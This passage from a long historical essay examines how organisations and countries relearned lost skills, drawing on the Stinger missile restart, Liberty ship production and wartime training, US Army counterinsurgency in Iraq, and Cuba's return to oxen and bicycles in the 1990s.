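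Raytheon called back retired engineers, some in their seventies. Wes Kremer, who ran its missile business, told the news site Defense One in 2023 that they were teaching new employees how to build the weapon, while colleagues retrieved old test equipment from warehouses. Raytheon needed the retirees because it had decided to keep the old design. Automating the assembly would have meant redesigning the missile and having it certified again, so workers had to learn slow, decades-old manual steps, such as fitting the nose cone.

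Retirees could not supply the missing parts. Hayes said that some components were no longer on the market and that Raytheon would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker, which finds the target. A retired engineer might remember what a discontinued chip did, but the company would still have to find a substitute, test it and get it approved.

Neither man published a breakdown of the four years, and they stressed different causes. Hayes talked about materials, whereas Kremer blamed the wait largely on setting up the factory and training its workers. Raytheon's production in 2022 favours Hayes's explanation. The company was still making small numbers of Stingers for a foreign customer, so it had not completely lost the ability to build them, and a very limited stock of material held that production back. Lost skill probably made it harder to expand the workforce, while obsolete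 parts determined how soon the company could make missiles in quantity, however many people it trained.

### Doing the work or teaching it

The few experts best able to do the work in an emergency are usually also the best able to teach it, and they can't do both full-time. American air traffic control had this problem for years after 1981. The NTSB found that controllers worked especially long hours when they were also training newcomers, and GAO reported shortcomings in both the amount and the quality of that training. Supervisors could not oversee trainees while they were directing planes themselves.

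Many experienced people also planned to leave soon. GAO asked controllers and supervisors who could retire immediately or within two years whether they would, and 84 per cent of the controllers and 81 per cent of the supervisors said yes. The FAA had been planning for 14 per cent of those eligible to retire. Retirees who return to help are likely to be older still, and few will want to stay for years.

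Recalling former staff can therefore fill a gap quickly while people who remember the work are alive and willing, as it did in the control towers and to a smaller extent at Hydro. It seldom adds lasting capacity unless those people spend much of their time teaching. Raytheon used its retirees mainly as teachers, which did little for output in the first year but left the company with younger workers who could build the missile. An organization that puts every returning expert on the production line will get more done at first, but may have to call the same people back in the next emergency, when they are older and fewer. A country with too few experts to do the work, as the United States had in several industries in 1940, has to rely on teaching novices from the start.

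## American war production, 1940 to 1945

American shipyards offer the best evidence that a country can relearn a skill quickly by teaching novices. Between 1922 and 1937 they built only two dry-cargo merchant ships and a few tankers, according to Professional Mariner's *Liberty ships*. During the Second World War, 16 yards delivered 2,699 ships of a single class, the Liberty ship, according to Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1999). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) reports that the nine yards that each delivered at least 100 Liberty ships took an average of 237 days to build their first, from laying the keel to delivery. Four of these yards reached a two hundredth ship, which took them 32 days.

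### How much the yards had forgotten

After the First World War, the United States had more cargo ships than it could use, and for years hardly anyone ordered new ones. Only 16 per cent of the merchant fleet of 1939 dated from the previous 15 years, according to the American Historical Association's *What Shall We Do with Our Merchant Fleet?* (1946). But the yards kept repairing ships and building warships and passenger liners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 91,000 shipyard workers in January 1923 and about 49,000 at the lowest point, in April 1933. So the country had lost most of its practice in building freighters, but tens of thousands of people still cut plate, fitted pipes and installed engines.

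The recovery also began well before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Congress paid for new warships in 1933 and passed an act to revive the merchant fleet in 1936. By June 1940 the yards employed 168,000 people. That autumn a British mission arrived to order 60 cargo ships, found too few building berths, and in December signed contracts that included new yards in Maine and California. On 3 January 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt announced an American programme of 200 similar ships, which became the Liberty ships. The National Park Service's *Ships from the Home Front* records that the first was launched on 27 September 1941 and entered service at the end of the year. When the United States joined the war, its shipyards already had 556,000 workers.

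The first usable output therefore came about a year after Roosevelt's announcement. Output peaked in December 1943, almost three years after the announcement. That month, yards working for the Maritime Commission, the government's merchant shipping agency, delivered just over two million tons of ships, up from 198,000 in January 1942. Counting from Pearl Harbor would make the recovery look a year faster than it was.

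The Maritime Commission's chairman, Admiral Emory Land, had doubted that a large programme would work. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 1990) reprints his memoranda. In November 1940 Land estimated that two new yards could deliver a first ship in a year and 60 ships in two years. Ten days later he advised against starting any yards beyond those for the British, and predicted "great disappointments" if the government tried. His estimate for the first ship was about right, but he was far too pessimistic about what a larger programme could do.

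Land correctly predicted shortages of managers, engineers, foremen and skilled shipbuilders, as well as of machine tools, forgings and steel. The programme worked around many of these by making the ships easier to build. The Liberty ship was slow and plain, and it had an old-fashioned piston steam engine because the Navy needed the country's turbine makers. Bridge builders and structural steel firms could make many of the parts. Land called such work "a contracting assembly proposition more than a shipbuilding proposition", and to that extent the country avoided relearning the old craft.

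The United States had to train many new workers. Employment in Pacific coast shipyards rose from 18,400 in January 1940 to 592,900 in July 1943. Even if every original worker stayed, there were about 31 newcomers for each of them.

### The learning curve at one yard

In most yards, workers assembled large sections of the ship on land, where they could turn the steel to a convenient angle for welding. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. As a yard built more ships, each one took less labour. Such a fall in time or cost per unit as an organization makes more of the same thing is known as a learning curve, and engineers usually write it like this:

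$$H(n) = H(m)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *H*(*n*) is the number of labour hours for the *n*th ship, *m* is an earlier ship, and *b* measures how steeply the hours fall. In this formula, the hours per ship fall by the same percentage each time a yard's total output doubles.

The yard that the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls "B" was evidently the contractor Henry Kaiser's second yard at Richmond, California. Its first ten Liberties took an average of 1,009,000 hours each, and ships 291 to 300 took 275,000, or 27 per cent as many. Between the midpoints of those two batches, ships 5.5 and 295.5, cumulative output rose about 54-fold, or 5.75 doublings. Hours per ship therefore fell by an average of about 20 per cent with each doubling, which makes *b* about 0.33.

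| Ships | Actual hours per ship | Hours on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,009,000 | 1,009,000 |
| 11–20 | 809,000 | 720,000 |
| 41–50 | 590,000 | 506,000 |
| 91–100 | 544,000 | 398,000 |
| 131–140 | 331,000 | 355,000 |
| 191–200 | 301,000 | 315,000 |
| 291–300 | 275,000 | 275,000 |

The curve matches the first and last batches because it was fitted to those two, but it fits the batches in between less well. Between ships 91–100 and ships 131–140, the hours fell by 39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent on the curve. Such a sudden drop looks more like the result of new equipment or a reorganized yard than of thousands of welders slowly getting better. After ship 200, the yard hardly improved.

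Other yards learned at different rates. Thompson cites a wartime analyst, Allan Searle, who found that each doubling of output saved 12 to 24 per cent of the labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put experience among the most important causes, but it also noted that the yards with the lowest hours had plenty of open land. Their cranes could lift 80 tons, compared with 20 at other yards.

### New equipment and cracked hulls

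For decades economists treated the Liberty ships as an unusually clean example of learning by doing. They had no good figures for equipment, so they used the number of building berths instead, which hardly changed. Thompson found the missing records in the National Archives. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the government eventually invested three times the amount approved for the original 14 berths. The additional money paid for improvements such as more prefabrication space, automatic welding gear and bigger cranes.

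Calship also started building ships before it had finished the yard. Its first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.73 million labor hours, and its last took 48 days and 475,000 labor hours. Some of that improvement came from having the cranes in place.

Thompson (1997), an early draft of the study, went further and concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the gain. The draft's method made this result almost inevitable. It assumed that completing the yard accounted for all the improvement over the first 20 ships. For later ships, it used cumulative output to help estimate how much equipment the yard had, so any benefit of experience would have looked like a benefit of equipment. Cumulative output and equipment rose almost in step at Calship, which makes their effects very hard to separate. The published version, Thompson (2001), claims only that including the new equipment figures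 considerably changes estimates of learning.

Equipment and experience were probably hard to separate in practice too. Thompson quotes a history of the programme in which Admiral Howard Vickery, Land's deputy, travelled from yard to yard, telling each what the others were doing better and often suggesting new equipment. A yard that bought a larger crane on his advice was using what another yard had learned.

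Thompson also found problems with the ships' quality. In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures serious enough to endanger the ship, and another 291 had lesser fractures, together about 15 per cent of the fleet. Investigators found poor supervision and bad welds. Some welders, who earned bonuses for speed, had filled joints with loose pieces of metal and covered them with a thin weld.

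At Calship, ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Thompson estimated that, for ships begun before May 1943, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the chance of a fracture from almost nothing to nearly one in three. Design changes that spring reduced that chance to about one in ten. Hurried work may not explain all the fractures, since metallurgists later found that much of the steel turned brittle in the cold.

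The fractures were alarming, but they cancel little of the gain. When Thompson converted repairs and lost service into hours of labour, the expected loss never exceeded 3 per cent of the hours the first ships had taken to build. Officials had also knowingly put speed ahead of durability. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected the ships, told its surveyors and the yards that early completion mattered more than perfect durability. One hull in seven cracked, and a country relearning how to run nuclear reactors or air traffic control could not accept a similar failure rate as readily.

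### Training Within Industry

Few skilled workers knew how to teach the newcomers. In 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry, a service that taught supervisors in war plants to instruct workers, manage people and improve working methods. It certified about 1.75 million people over the next five years. Its best-known course, Job Instruction, took ten hours. Its trainers also trained other trainers from a detailed script, which allowed a small staff to reach many plants.

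The course began with a demonstration. The trainer explained in words how to tie an electrician's knot and asked a volunteer to tie it, which the volunteer usually couldn't do. Then the trainer tied the knot without explaining it, and that seldom worked either. Only after this did the trainer teach it properly, in four steps:

1. Prepare the worker: put them at ease, and find out what they already know.
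2. Present the job: show and explain one step at a time, stressing the points that make or break it.
3. Have the worker try it, then do it again while explaining each point aloud.
4. Let the worker do the job alone, name someone to ask for help, and check often at first.

Before teaching a job, the supervisor wrote a "breakdown" that listed its steps and, beside each, the knack that made it work. A grinder, for example, might know by feel how hard to press but never have said so. Writing the breakdown forced people to put some of this knowledge into words while they were still there to ask. The method came largely from Charles Allen, who had trained shipyard instructors during the First World War.

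The forces needed hundreds more lens grinders for gunsights and periscopes, and the traditional apprenticeship was far too slow. According to the programme's final report, from 1945, the staff split the craft into separate jobs, kept the hardest for experienced grinders, and trained newcomers in one of the simpler jobs at a time. Admirers of the programme often say that it cut the training of a lens grinder from five years to a few months, but that comparison leaves out the change in the work itself.

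The five years and the few months are therefore training times for two different jobs. After a few months, a newcomer could do part of the old craftsman's work, and the factory could produce lenses only because it still had craftsmen to do the rest. That may be enough in an emergency. But the short training time depended on experts who had completed the longer training and knew the craft well enough to say which parts a beginner could safely do.

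The economists Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli studied the programme's effect using records of all 11,575 firms that applied for it. They compared firms that received training with firms that applied but never got any. Zviran's *Value of Management Training and Specifically HR Training* reproduces the main results. Training in how to manage people raised sales, productivity and return on assets by 4 to 5.5 per cent a year. The two other kinds raised them by 2.5 to 3.8 per cent and 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. The gains grew over time as firms adopted more of what their managers had learned.

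Those are large effects for such short courses. The estimates assume that the firms that missed out would have done as well as the ones that got in if they had also received the training, but the firms were not chosen at random. The estimates also cover the performance of whole firms over many years, so they are better evidence that good teaching has lasting effects than that it made a welder or a lens grinder competent sooner.

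### Aircraft plants under strain

Aircraft makers were learning a new skill rather than recovering a lost one. Their industry was young, and the average plant dated from 1934. They had to learn to make planes in large numbers after previously building them almost by hand. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, which some leading economists thought was beyond the country's capacity. The industry built nearly twice that number in 1944 alone.

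It is hard to measure how much the plants learned, because the government sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver. A plant with large output may have already been efficient before it received those orders. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used wartime records to show that the plants that built up the most experience had already been more productive a year earlier.

To get round the problem, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers, every bomber plant got more orders, whether or not it was efficient. He therefore predicted each production line's orders from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. A 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. After such an increase, productivity grew 60 to 100 per cent faster in plants that were already running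 their machines or workers hardest than in other plants.

Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant that is already full can't meet a new order by adding a shift, as one with spare capacity can, so it has to find a better way to work. The strained plants subcontracted more work and did more to keep their staff from quitting or missing work. They also seem to have been quicker to replace custom building with production lines, though the evidence for that is only suggestive. Ilzetzki's method can't fully separate the effect of experience from the effect of producing at a larger scale. Still, his findings are encouraging for emergency relearning, since the pressure that managers usually fear seems to have helped.

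Increased orders did not account for all of the fall in costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected labour data for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles and cost data for more than 500 military products. In most industries output rises over time, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether output or the passage of time lowers costs, but wartime output rose sharply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

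Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in costs across their data to experience with the particular product and half to a general trend over time. The trend covers improvements that would have happened anyway, such as better methods from other industries. On average, then, a government that doubled its orders could speed up about half of the improvement. The split varied widely, and for some products experience made little difference.

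### The cost to the rest of industry

Ships and aircraft were the successes, but they were not typical of American manufacturing. The economic historian Alexander Field calculated in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) that productivity across all manufacturing, counting both labour and capital, fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or more than a tenth in total.

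Field's result is compatible with the learning curves. A factory that switches from cars to bombers is bad at making bombers at first, and it improves from that low point. Managers also had to work around shortages, which shipyards helped cause by competing with every other war industry for steel, copper, machine tools and engines. Bourneuf says the yards took on more than 1.5 million extra workers, and their suppliers at least another million, just as the armed forces were trying to recruit ten million. He thinks a modest shipbuilding programme between the wars would have cost less than the scramble of 1941 and 1942.

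The United States could spend heavily on relearning a few skills because the rest of its economy kept running. It did not have enough workers and steel to do the same in every industry at once.

### What the country still had

Measured against the three stores of skill, American merchant shipbuilding in 1940 had too few practised people, but it still had some and could borrow most of what it lacked. The British mission of 1940 brought drawings for a cargo ship based on the *Dorington Court*, from a yard in Sunderland, and American naval architects adapted them. A University of Houston series on the history of engineering calls Kaiser an amateur, since he had worked on the Hoover and Grand Coulee dams but never on a ship. But his partner in the first yards was Todd, an established shipbuilder, and dam builders already knew how to organize thousands of people around heavy cranes.

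The United States also had the world's largest industrial economy. It could make its own steel, engines and welding equipment, and it had engineers to spare from other fields. Even so, Land thought machine tools were the worst material shortage of the whole defence programme. A country that had also delegated its toolmaking would have had to relearn it before it could equip a shipyard. Present-day American shipyards have had far less industry around them to draw on.

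At the start, war production could draw on the millions of Americans still out of work in 1940. But Ilzetzki points out that the economy was close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor. Most of the growth in shipyard employment came after that, when the yards had to attract people from other jobs and from outside the workforce.

Finally, nobody bombed the American yards. Britain had sought ships from America partly because its own berths were full and were also needed for warships. The United States had 27 months between the outbreak of war in Europe and its own entry, and it spent the last of them building yards and making its early mistakes. Even so, its merchant yards did not deliver a million tons in a month until September 1942. For most of that year, the Allies lost ships faster than they could replace them.

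## The US military's relearning of counterinsurgency

Counterinsurgency is the fight against armed rebels who hide among civilians. The US Army took about three and a half years to adopt earlier armies' counterinsurgency methods across Iraq, longer than the shipyards took to reach peak output after Roosevelt's announcement. The Army took longer even though any good library in 2003 held much of what those armies had learned, and counterinsurgency needs little special equipment, unlike shipbuilding in 1941, which required steel, cranes and berths.

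A conventional army tries to find and destroy enemy units. Insurgents wear no uniforms, so soldiers depend on local people to point them out, and few people will take that risk unless the soldiers can protect them afterwards. Counterinsurgents therefore live in small posts among the population, patrol on foot, build up local police and stay when the fighting has moved on. The manual that the Army and Marine Corps published in 2006 also called for soldiers to be "nation-builders as well as warriors", with duties that included fighting corruption and delivering economic projects, according to World Politics Review's *Counterinsurgency*.

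### What the Army stopped teaching

*The Evolution and Importance of Army/Marine Corps Field Manual 3-24, Counterinsurgency* cites General Jack Keane, a former vice chief of staff, who said that after Vietnam the Army got rid of everything it had on irregular warfare because people associated the subject with losing that war. Nagl, who wrote the paper and was one of the officers who helped write the 2006 manual, says that when the Iraqi insurgency began, the Army had not published a counterinsurgency manual for more than 20 years. He thinks most officers knew more about the American Civil War than about counterinsurgency.

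Simmons (2010), in *U.S. Counterinsurgency Doctrine (1980-2003)*, traces the decision partly to Colonel Harry Summers, who argued in *On Strategy* that the Army had paid too much attention to the guerrillas in Vietnam and too little to the conventional threat. This was easy to accept while Soviet tank armies were in Germany, and the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to confirm it. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, describes a similar return to conventional warfare after the First World War.

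The Army may have had little counterinsurgency skill to lose. *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) recounts that President John F. Kennedy pressed counterinsurgency on the armed forces from 1961 and issued 23 memoranda about it. But General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff for much of the Iraq war, wrote that in Vietnam the Army had overpowered innovative ideas and learned less than it should have. So to some extent, the soldiers in Iraq were learning something that most of their predecessors had never practised.

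Other people had kept the knowledge. Special forces still trained foreign armies to fight insurgents, as they had in El Salvador in the 1980s. Every service was formally required to have forces ready for that work, as Small Wars Journal's *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence* (2008) pointed out, but the requirement had not kept regular units in practice. The British Army had fought insurgents in Malaya and had spent more than 30 years patrolling Northern Ireland. A few Americans kept writing about the subject, including Nagl, whose doctoral thesis compared Malaya with Vietnam. Nagl thinks that perhaps no book influenced the 2006 manual more than a 1964 work by David Galula, a French veteran of the war in Algeria.

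So the documents had survived, and the Army still had some people with counterinsurgency experience, though nearly all the Vietnam veterans had retired. It was weakest in the third store of skill, because its schools and training centres prepared soldiers for a different kind of war.

### From the invasion to the surge

American and allied troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. By late summer they faced an insurgency, and each commander improvised. In Mosul, Major General David Petraeus focused on local government and the economy. Some other divisions relied on raids and mass arrests, which probably created new enemies. The Army's doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, issued an interim counterinsurgency manual on 1 October 2004.

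In 2005 a few units became good at counterinsurgency. Colonel H.R. McMaster's regiment set up small posts inside the northern city of Tal Afar. At al-Qaim, on the Syrian border, a Marine battalion fought alongside a tribe that had turned against al-Qaida in Iraq, the most ruthless of the Sunni insurgent groups.

Training also began to change. By early 2006 General George Casey, who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq, had opened a school near Baghdad where arriving officers took a short counterinsurgency course. The National Training Center in the California desert, which the Army had built to rehearse tank battles, now had mock Iraqi villages with Arabic-speaking actors.

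Petraeus took charge of Fort Leavenworth in October 2005. Soon afterwards *Military Review*, the Army journal published there, ran a blunt article by a British brigadier, *Changing the Army for Counterinsurgency Operations* (Aylwin-Foster, 2005). Drawing on his service with the Americans in Iraq, he argued that the Army was too inclined to use force. The editors added a note that they did not necessarily agree.

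The historian Conrad Crane, a West Point classmate of Petraeus, gathered a team in December 2005 to write a permanent manual, and they had a draft in two months. Soldiers, academics, journalists and human rights advocates criticized it at a conference in February 2006, and Nagl found the journalists and advocates the most perceptive. Revision took the rest of the year, and the Army and Marine Corps released Field Manual 3-24 on 15 December 2006. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC and the Release of FM 3-24, Counterinsurgency* calls it the first formal manual of its kind since the Vietnam War.

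But at the time, Casey and the high command in Baghdad wanted to hand the war over to Iraqi forces, and most American troops worked from large fortified bases. Colonel Sean MacFarland's brigade in Ramadi was an exception. In the autumn of 2006 it protected a tribal leader, Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, whose followers had turned on al-Qaida. Other Sunni groups followed in what became known as the Awakening, and the Americans paid their fighters, the Sons of Iraq, about $300 a month each.

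On 10 January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the surge, which sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq. He put Petraeus in command, and Petraeus told units throughout the country to move into small bases, patrol on foot and protect civilians.

### Recognizing, writing and practising

| | First instance | Across the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the insurgency | July 2003 | January 2007 |
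| Writing the methods down | October 2004 | December 2006 |
| Practising them | 2003 to 2005, in a few cities | from February 2007 |

American leaders took different lengths of time to recognise the insurgency in Iraq. General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, spoke publicly of a guerrilla campaign in July 2003. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was still objecting to the word "insurgency" in November 2005. The president did not change the strategy until January 2007.

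The Army wrote its counterinsurgency manual quickly once a senior officer wanted it done. Petraeus's team published it 14 months after he arrived at Fort Leavenworth and spent most of that time revising it. Much of the manual's advice was already in David Galula's work, so the Army could probably have published something similar two years earlier.

Counterinsurgency practice spread slowly, partly because the Army replaced whole brigades about once a year. Soldiers who had got to know a city and its sheikhs went home, and their successors started again. Beliefs were another obstacle. RAND's *Doctrine of Eternal Recurrence*, by the political scientist Austin Long, compared the 1960s with the years 2003 to 2006 and found that ingrained ideas about war influenced operations far more than written doctrine did. A manual's publication date is therefore a poor guide to when an army has recovered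 a skill.

By the end of 2006, about 3,000 American service members had died in Iraq. The insurgents could inflict these losses but could not destroy the Army, so it had years to learn. People might not have that long in an AI crisis.

### What brought the violence down

American military deaths in Iraq fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths from more than 1,700 to about 500. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro made the most thorough attempt to explain the fall in *Testing the Surge* (2012). They used 193,264 military records of violent incidents between 2004 and 2008, and interviewed 70 officers who had fought there. For 38 areas, they compared the trend in violence over the three months before the local Sons of Iraq formed with the trend over the three months after. To make quiet and violent areas comparable, they expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of the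 area's worst month.

On average, violence was falling by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq appeared and by 5.8 points afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Only three areas clearly supported the view that more troops and new methods would have been enough without the Awakening.

Biddle and colleagues conclude that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have worked alone. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaida at least four times in 2004 and 2005, and in at least three of those cases al-Qaida's counterattacks seem to have decided the outcome. Al-Qaida had killed almost half the founding elders of one group, the Anbar People's Council, by late January 2006. In 2007 American troops lived close enough to protect such allies. In return, former insurgents told them who the remaining fighters were, where they built their bombs and which roads they had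 mined. The Army relearned how to work with people who had this knowledge, which no manual could have taught, but it never acquired the knowledge itself.

The statistics are less convincing evidence that the Sons of Iraq reduced violence than the averages suggest. In 19 of the areas, violence had been rising before the Sons of Iraq formed, and in all 19 it then fell. But violence was falling across the country, so it would probably have soon started falling in those areas anyway. In the other 19 areas, the trend improved in only five, and the published averages imply that the typical decline slowed from about 12 points a month to about 2. The decline may have slowed because those areas had less violence left. Still, a similar pattern could have appeared even if the Sons of Iraq had made little difference.

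In 2013 Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues objected in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* that the study left out places where no Sons of Iraq had formed, so it had no comparison group. They also found that in eight of the areas that the study counted as supporting its thesis, violence was trending down before the group appeared. They thought a more important factor was the ceasefire that Muqtada al-Sadr, who led the main Shiite militia, declared at the end of August 2007. Recorded civilian deaths fell from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September. That comparison overstates the ceasefire's effect, because in mid-August bombers killed several hundred people in a single day in Yazidi villages in the north, an attack unconnected with al-Sadr's militia. Biddle and colleagues see the ceasefire as partly a result of the surge and the Awakening, which left al-Sadr with less popular support and more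 American troops to face.

Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who worked in Anbar province during the surge, give most of the credit to Iraqis and to earlier local practice. In the same exchange of letters, they argue that tribesmen at al-Qaim decisively defeated al-Qaida in 2005 with the help of one Marine battalion, and that the Anbar Awakening did not need the extra troops.

They also doubt that most units changed their methods in 2007. In Diyala province, surge troops mounted large operations with heavy firepower, and near one town they left a new outpost after about a month, and al-Qaida then returned. American air strikes killed 254 civilians across Iraq in 2006 and 681 in 2007. None of the officers Biddle and colleagues interviewed reported departing from the new doctrine, but few officers would volunteer that they had. February 2007 is therefore an early estimate of when the new methods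 became widespread.

Gian Gentile, who commanded a cavalry squadron in Baghdad in 2006, thought the change was small for a different reason. He said that units had been doing much the same before Petraeus arrived, except for living in combat outposts, and that others had "vastly overstated" the outposts' effect on the violence. Gentile had an interest in defending his own soldiers' record, but *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* gives him some support. Minkov and Tikuisis re-examined the incident records for that paper and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. If Gentile is right, the Army relearned counterinsurgency sooner than most accounts suggest, but gained less from it.

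Petraeus's executive officer, writing in the Israeli journal Azure, took the opposite view and credited the strategy of protecting the population, not the reinforcements. Nobody can fully separate their effects, because the two arrived together. Biddle and colleagues suspect that the methods mattered more, because the reinforcements and new Iraqi recruits enlarged the total force by less than 15 per cent. Local successes before 2007 also support this view, since the units involved had no surge troops to help them. The recovered skill probably saved lives, mainly by enabling the Army to protect Iraqis who changed sides, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to change sides.

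### The same methods in Afghanistan

The Army had a manual and thousands of experienced officers before its largest campaign in Afghanistan began. President Barack Obama roughly tripled the American force there, to about 100,000 by 2010. Its commanders, Stanley McChrystal and then Petraeus, applied the methods from Iraq. The extra troops left in 2012. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, while the last American soldiers were leaving.

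Biddle and colleagues had warned in 2012 against expecting results like those of 2007, because Afghanistan had no equivalent of the Awakening. The village defence forces that the Americans set up there had little training and, unlike many of the Sons of Iraq, had not been insurgents. Recruiting them therefore did not shrink the insurgency, and they had no inside knowledge of it. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2018 that gains in contested districts seldom lasted after foreign troops and civilians left. The Taliban also had a refuge in Pakistan, and the government they were fighting was weak and corrupt.

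This outcome counts against the claim that the methods alone reversed the course of the war in Iraq. It is less useful for judging how well the Army had relearned them, since a competent force can lose a war for reasons it doesn't control. Shipyard inspectors could count cracked hulls, but counterinsurgency has no comparable test, so an army may believe it has recovered the skill when it has only faced an easier opponent.

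### What the Army kept after 2011

American troops left Iraq in December 2011. A month later the Pentagon announced that it would no longer size its forces for large, prolonged stabilization campaigns, though it asked the services to preserve what they had learned. The Army went back to training mainly for conventional war, and in 2014 it closed its Irregular Warfare Center at Fort Leavenworth.

The Army kept much better records than it had after Vietnam. In 2013 the chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, commissioned a history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, by Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues. He insisted that it be unclassified because he believed a secret book would not circulate widely enough to change the Army. The Army revised the counterinsurgency manual in 2014. From 2018 it formed brigades that specialized in advising foreign forces, which kept some people in practice at one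 part of counterinsurgency.

The historian Thomas Mockaitis proposed leaving counterinsurgency to an enlarged special operations command, which would train regular soldiers if a large campaign required it. This would be much cheaper than keeping the whole Army in practice. But special forces already had the skill in 2003, and the regular Army still needed years to adopt it. Mockaitis's plan would work faster only if the special forces had enough instructors and the Army had rehearsed the training in advance.

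## Cuba's return to oxen and bicycles after 1990

In the early 1990s Cuba lost Soviet support and ran short of money and fuel, both of which the US Army had to spare while it relearned counterinsurgency. Cuban farmers went back to ploughing with oxen. Cubans call those years the Special Period, after the austerity programme the government declared in 1990. Relearning could not replace the missing diesel, so people reverted to older, less mechanized ways of working, and the country recovered at a lower level of output.

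### Farming and transport in 1989

Cuban farms had about 9,000 tractors before the 1959 revolution. SourceWatch's *Cuban Agriculture 1959-1989* puts the later figure at 90,000, more per person than anywhere else in Latin America, while the number of ox teams fell below 100,000. Machines harvested all the rice. In Havana most people travelled by bus.

Most of Cuba's tractors, harvesters, fertilizer and pesticides came from the Soviet Union and its trading partners, according to Horizonte Cubano's *An Examination of Cuba's Non-Sugar Agricultural Sector (1959–1990)*. SourceWatch says that Cuba imported nearly half of its fertilizer and 82 per cent of its pesticides. Green Left's *The greening of Cuba* gives more than 90 per cent for both, but includes imported ingredients that Cuban factories used. Imports may also have supplied as much as 57 per cent of the calories Cubans ate.

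The trade collapsed within about two years. Oil imports fell by 53 per cent almost at once, according to IATP's *Cuba*, and later to about a third of their former level. Green Left reports that imports of fertilizer and pesticides dropped by about 80 per cent and fuel for farming by half. Farms, buses and power stations all ran short of fuel at the same time, so none had any to spare for the others.

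### Oxen and the people who could drive them

When Soviet oil deliveries began to falter, the Ministry of Agriculture stopped using 10,000 tractors on livestock and forestry farms and replaced them with ox teams and horse-drawn carts. Reuters' *Cuba Idles Tractors Due to Fuel Shortage* adds that the cuts did not apply to sugar cane, the main export crop. By about 1994 Cuba had parked roughly half its tractors.

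Cuba had 500,000 oxen in 1960, 163,000 in 1990 and 380,000 in the late 1990s, according to figures from the historian David Edgerton quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The legacy of Fidel Castro* (2007). The number of working oxen more than doubled in under a decade after 1990. A calf takes about three years to grow strong enough for the plough, but the country had millions of cattle, so farmers could start by training young bulls they already had.

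Cuba also needed people who could train and drive oxen. Harman, drawing on the work of the American researcher Peter Rosset, says in *Cuba Parks its Tractors and Returns to Oxen* that many farmers learned from older ones. In *The Greening of Cuba*, Rosset quotes a Cuban who "had to hire some old campesinos", or peasants, from nearby villages as consultants. Teachers were not hard to find, because someone who had driven oxen at 20 in 1960 was only 50 in 1990, and tobacco growers had never stopped using them.

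In some districts the old skill was much harder to revive. About 15 years after the fuel ran short, Suárez, Ríos and Sotto (2005) wrote in *El tractor y la tracción animal* that it was still difficult to bring back oxen, even on a small scale, where tractors had always predominated. Farmers in those districts probably had few neighbours to copy, and some may have preferred to wait for diesel.

Even a skilled driver with a good team works far more slowly than a tractor. Suárez and colleagues, who worked on farm machinery for a state research institute, published average figures:

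| | Light tractor | Ox team | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per hectare | 2–3 | 25 | 100 |
| Hours worked per day | 8–16 | 5 | 5 |
| Hectares per day | 3–7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Edgerton says that the oxen replaced 40,000 tractors. The 217,000 additional animals made up about 108,000 teams, which could work about 22,000 hectares a day at 0.2 hectares per team. At the rates in the table, 40,000 tractors could have worked between 120,000 and 280,000 hectares a day, so the new teams replaced less than a fifth of the tractors' capacity.

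The real gap was probably smaller, because few tractors ran all day throughout the year. Oxen can also work in mud. The manager of a state farm in Villa Clara province said that tractors used to get stuck for more than a month in the rainy season, and that with oxen the farm harvested three crops a year instead of two. Each harvest was smaller, but the annual total was larger.

### Bicycles and buses

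In the cities, the government turned to bicycles. It bought about 1.2 million from China in the early 1990s, sold them cheaply to workers and students, and had Cuban factories make several hundred thousand more. Many adults in Havana had never cycled regularly, so they were learning the skill more than relearning it, but most people can learn to ride in a few days.

Bicycles were a poor substitute for long bus journeys, especially for old people and those who were eating less. Cuban engineers therefore built the "camel", a long passenger trailer pulled by a lorry. It carried 200 people or more, so it used less diesel per passenger. When more buses returned in the 2000s, many Cubans stopped cycling.

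### City gardens and smaller farms

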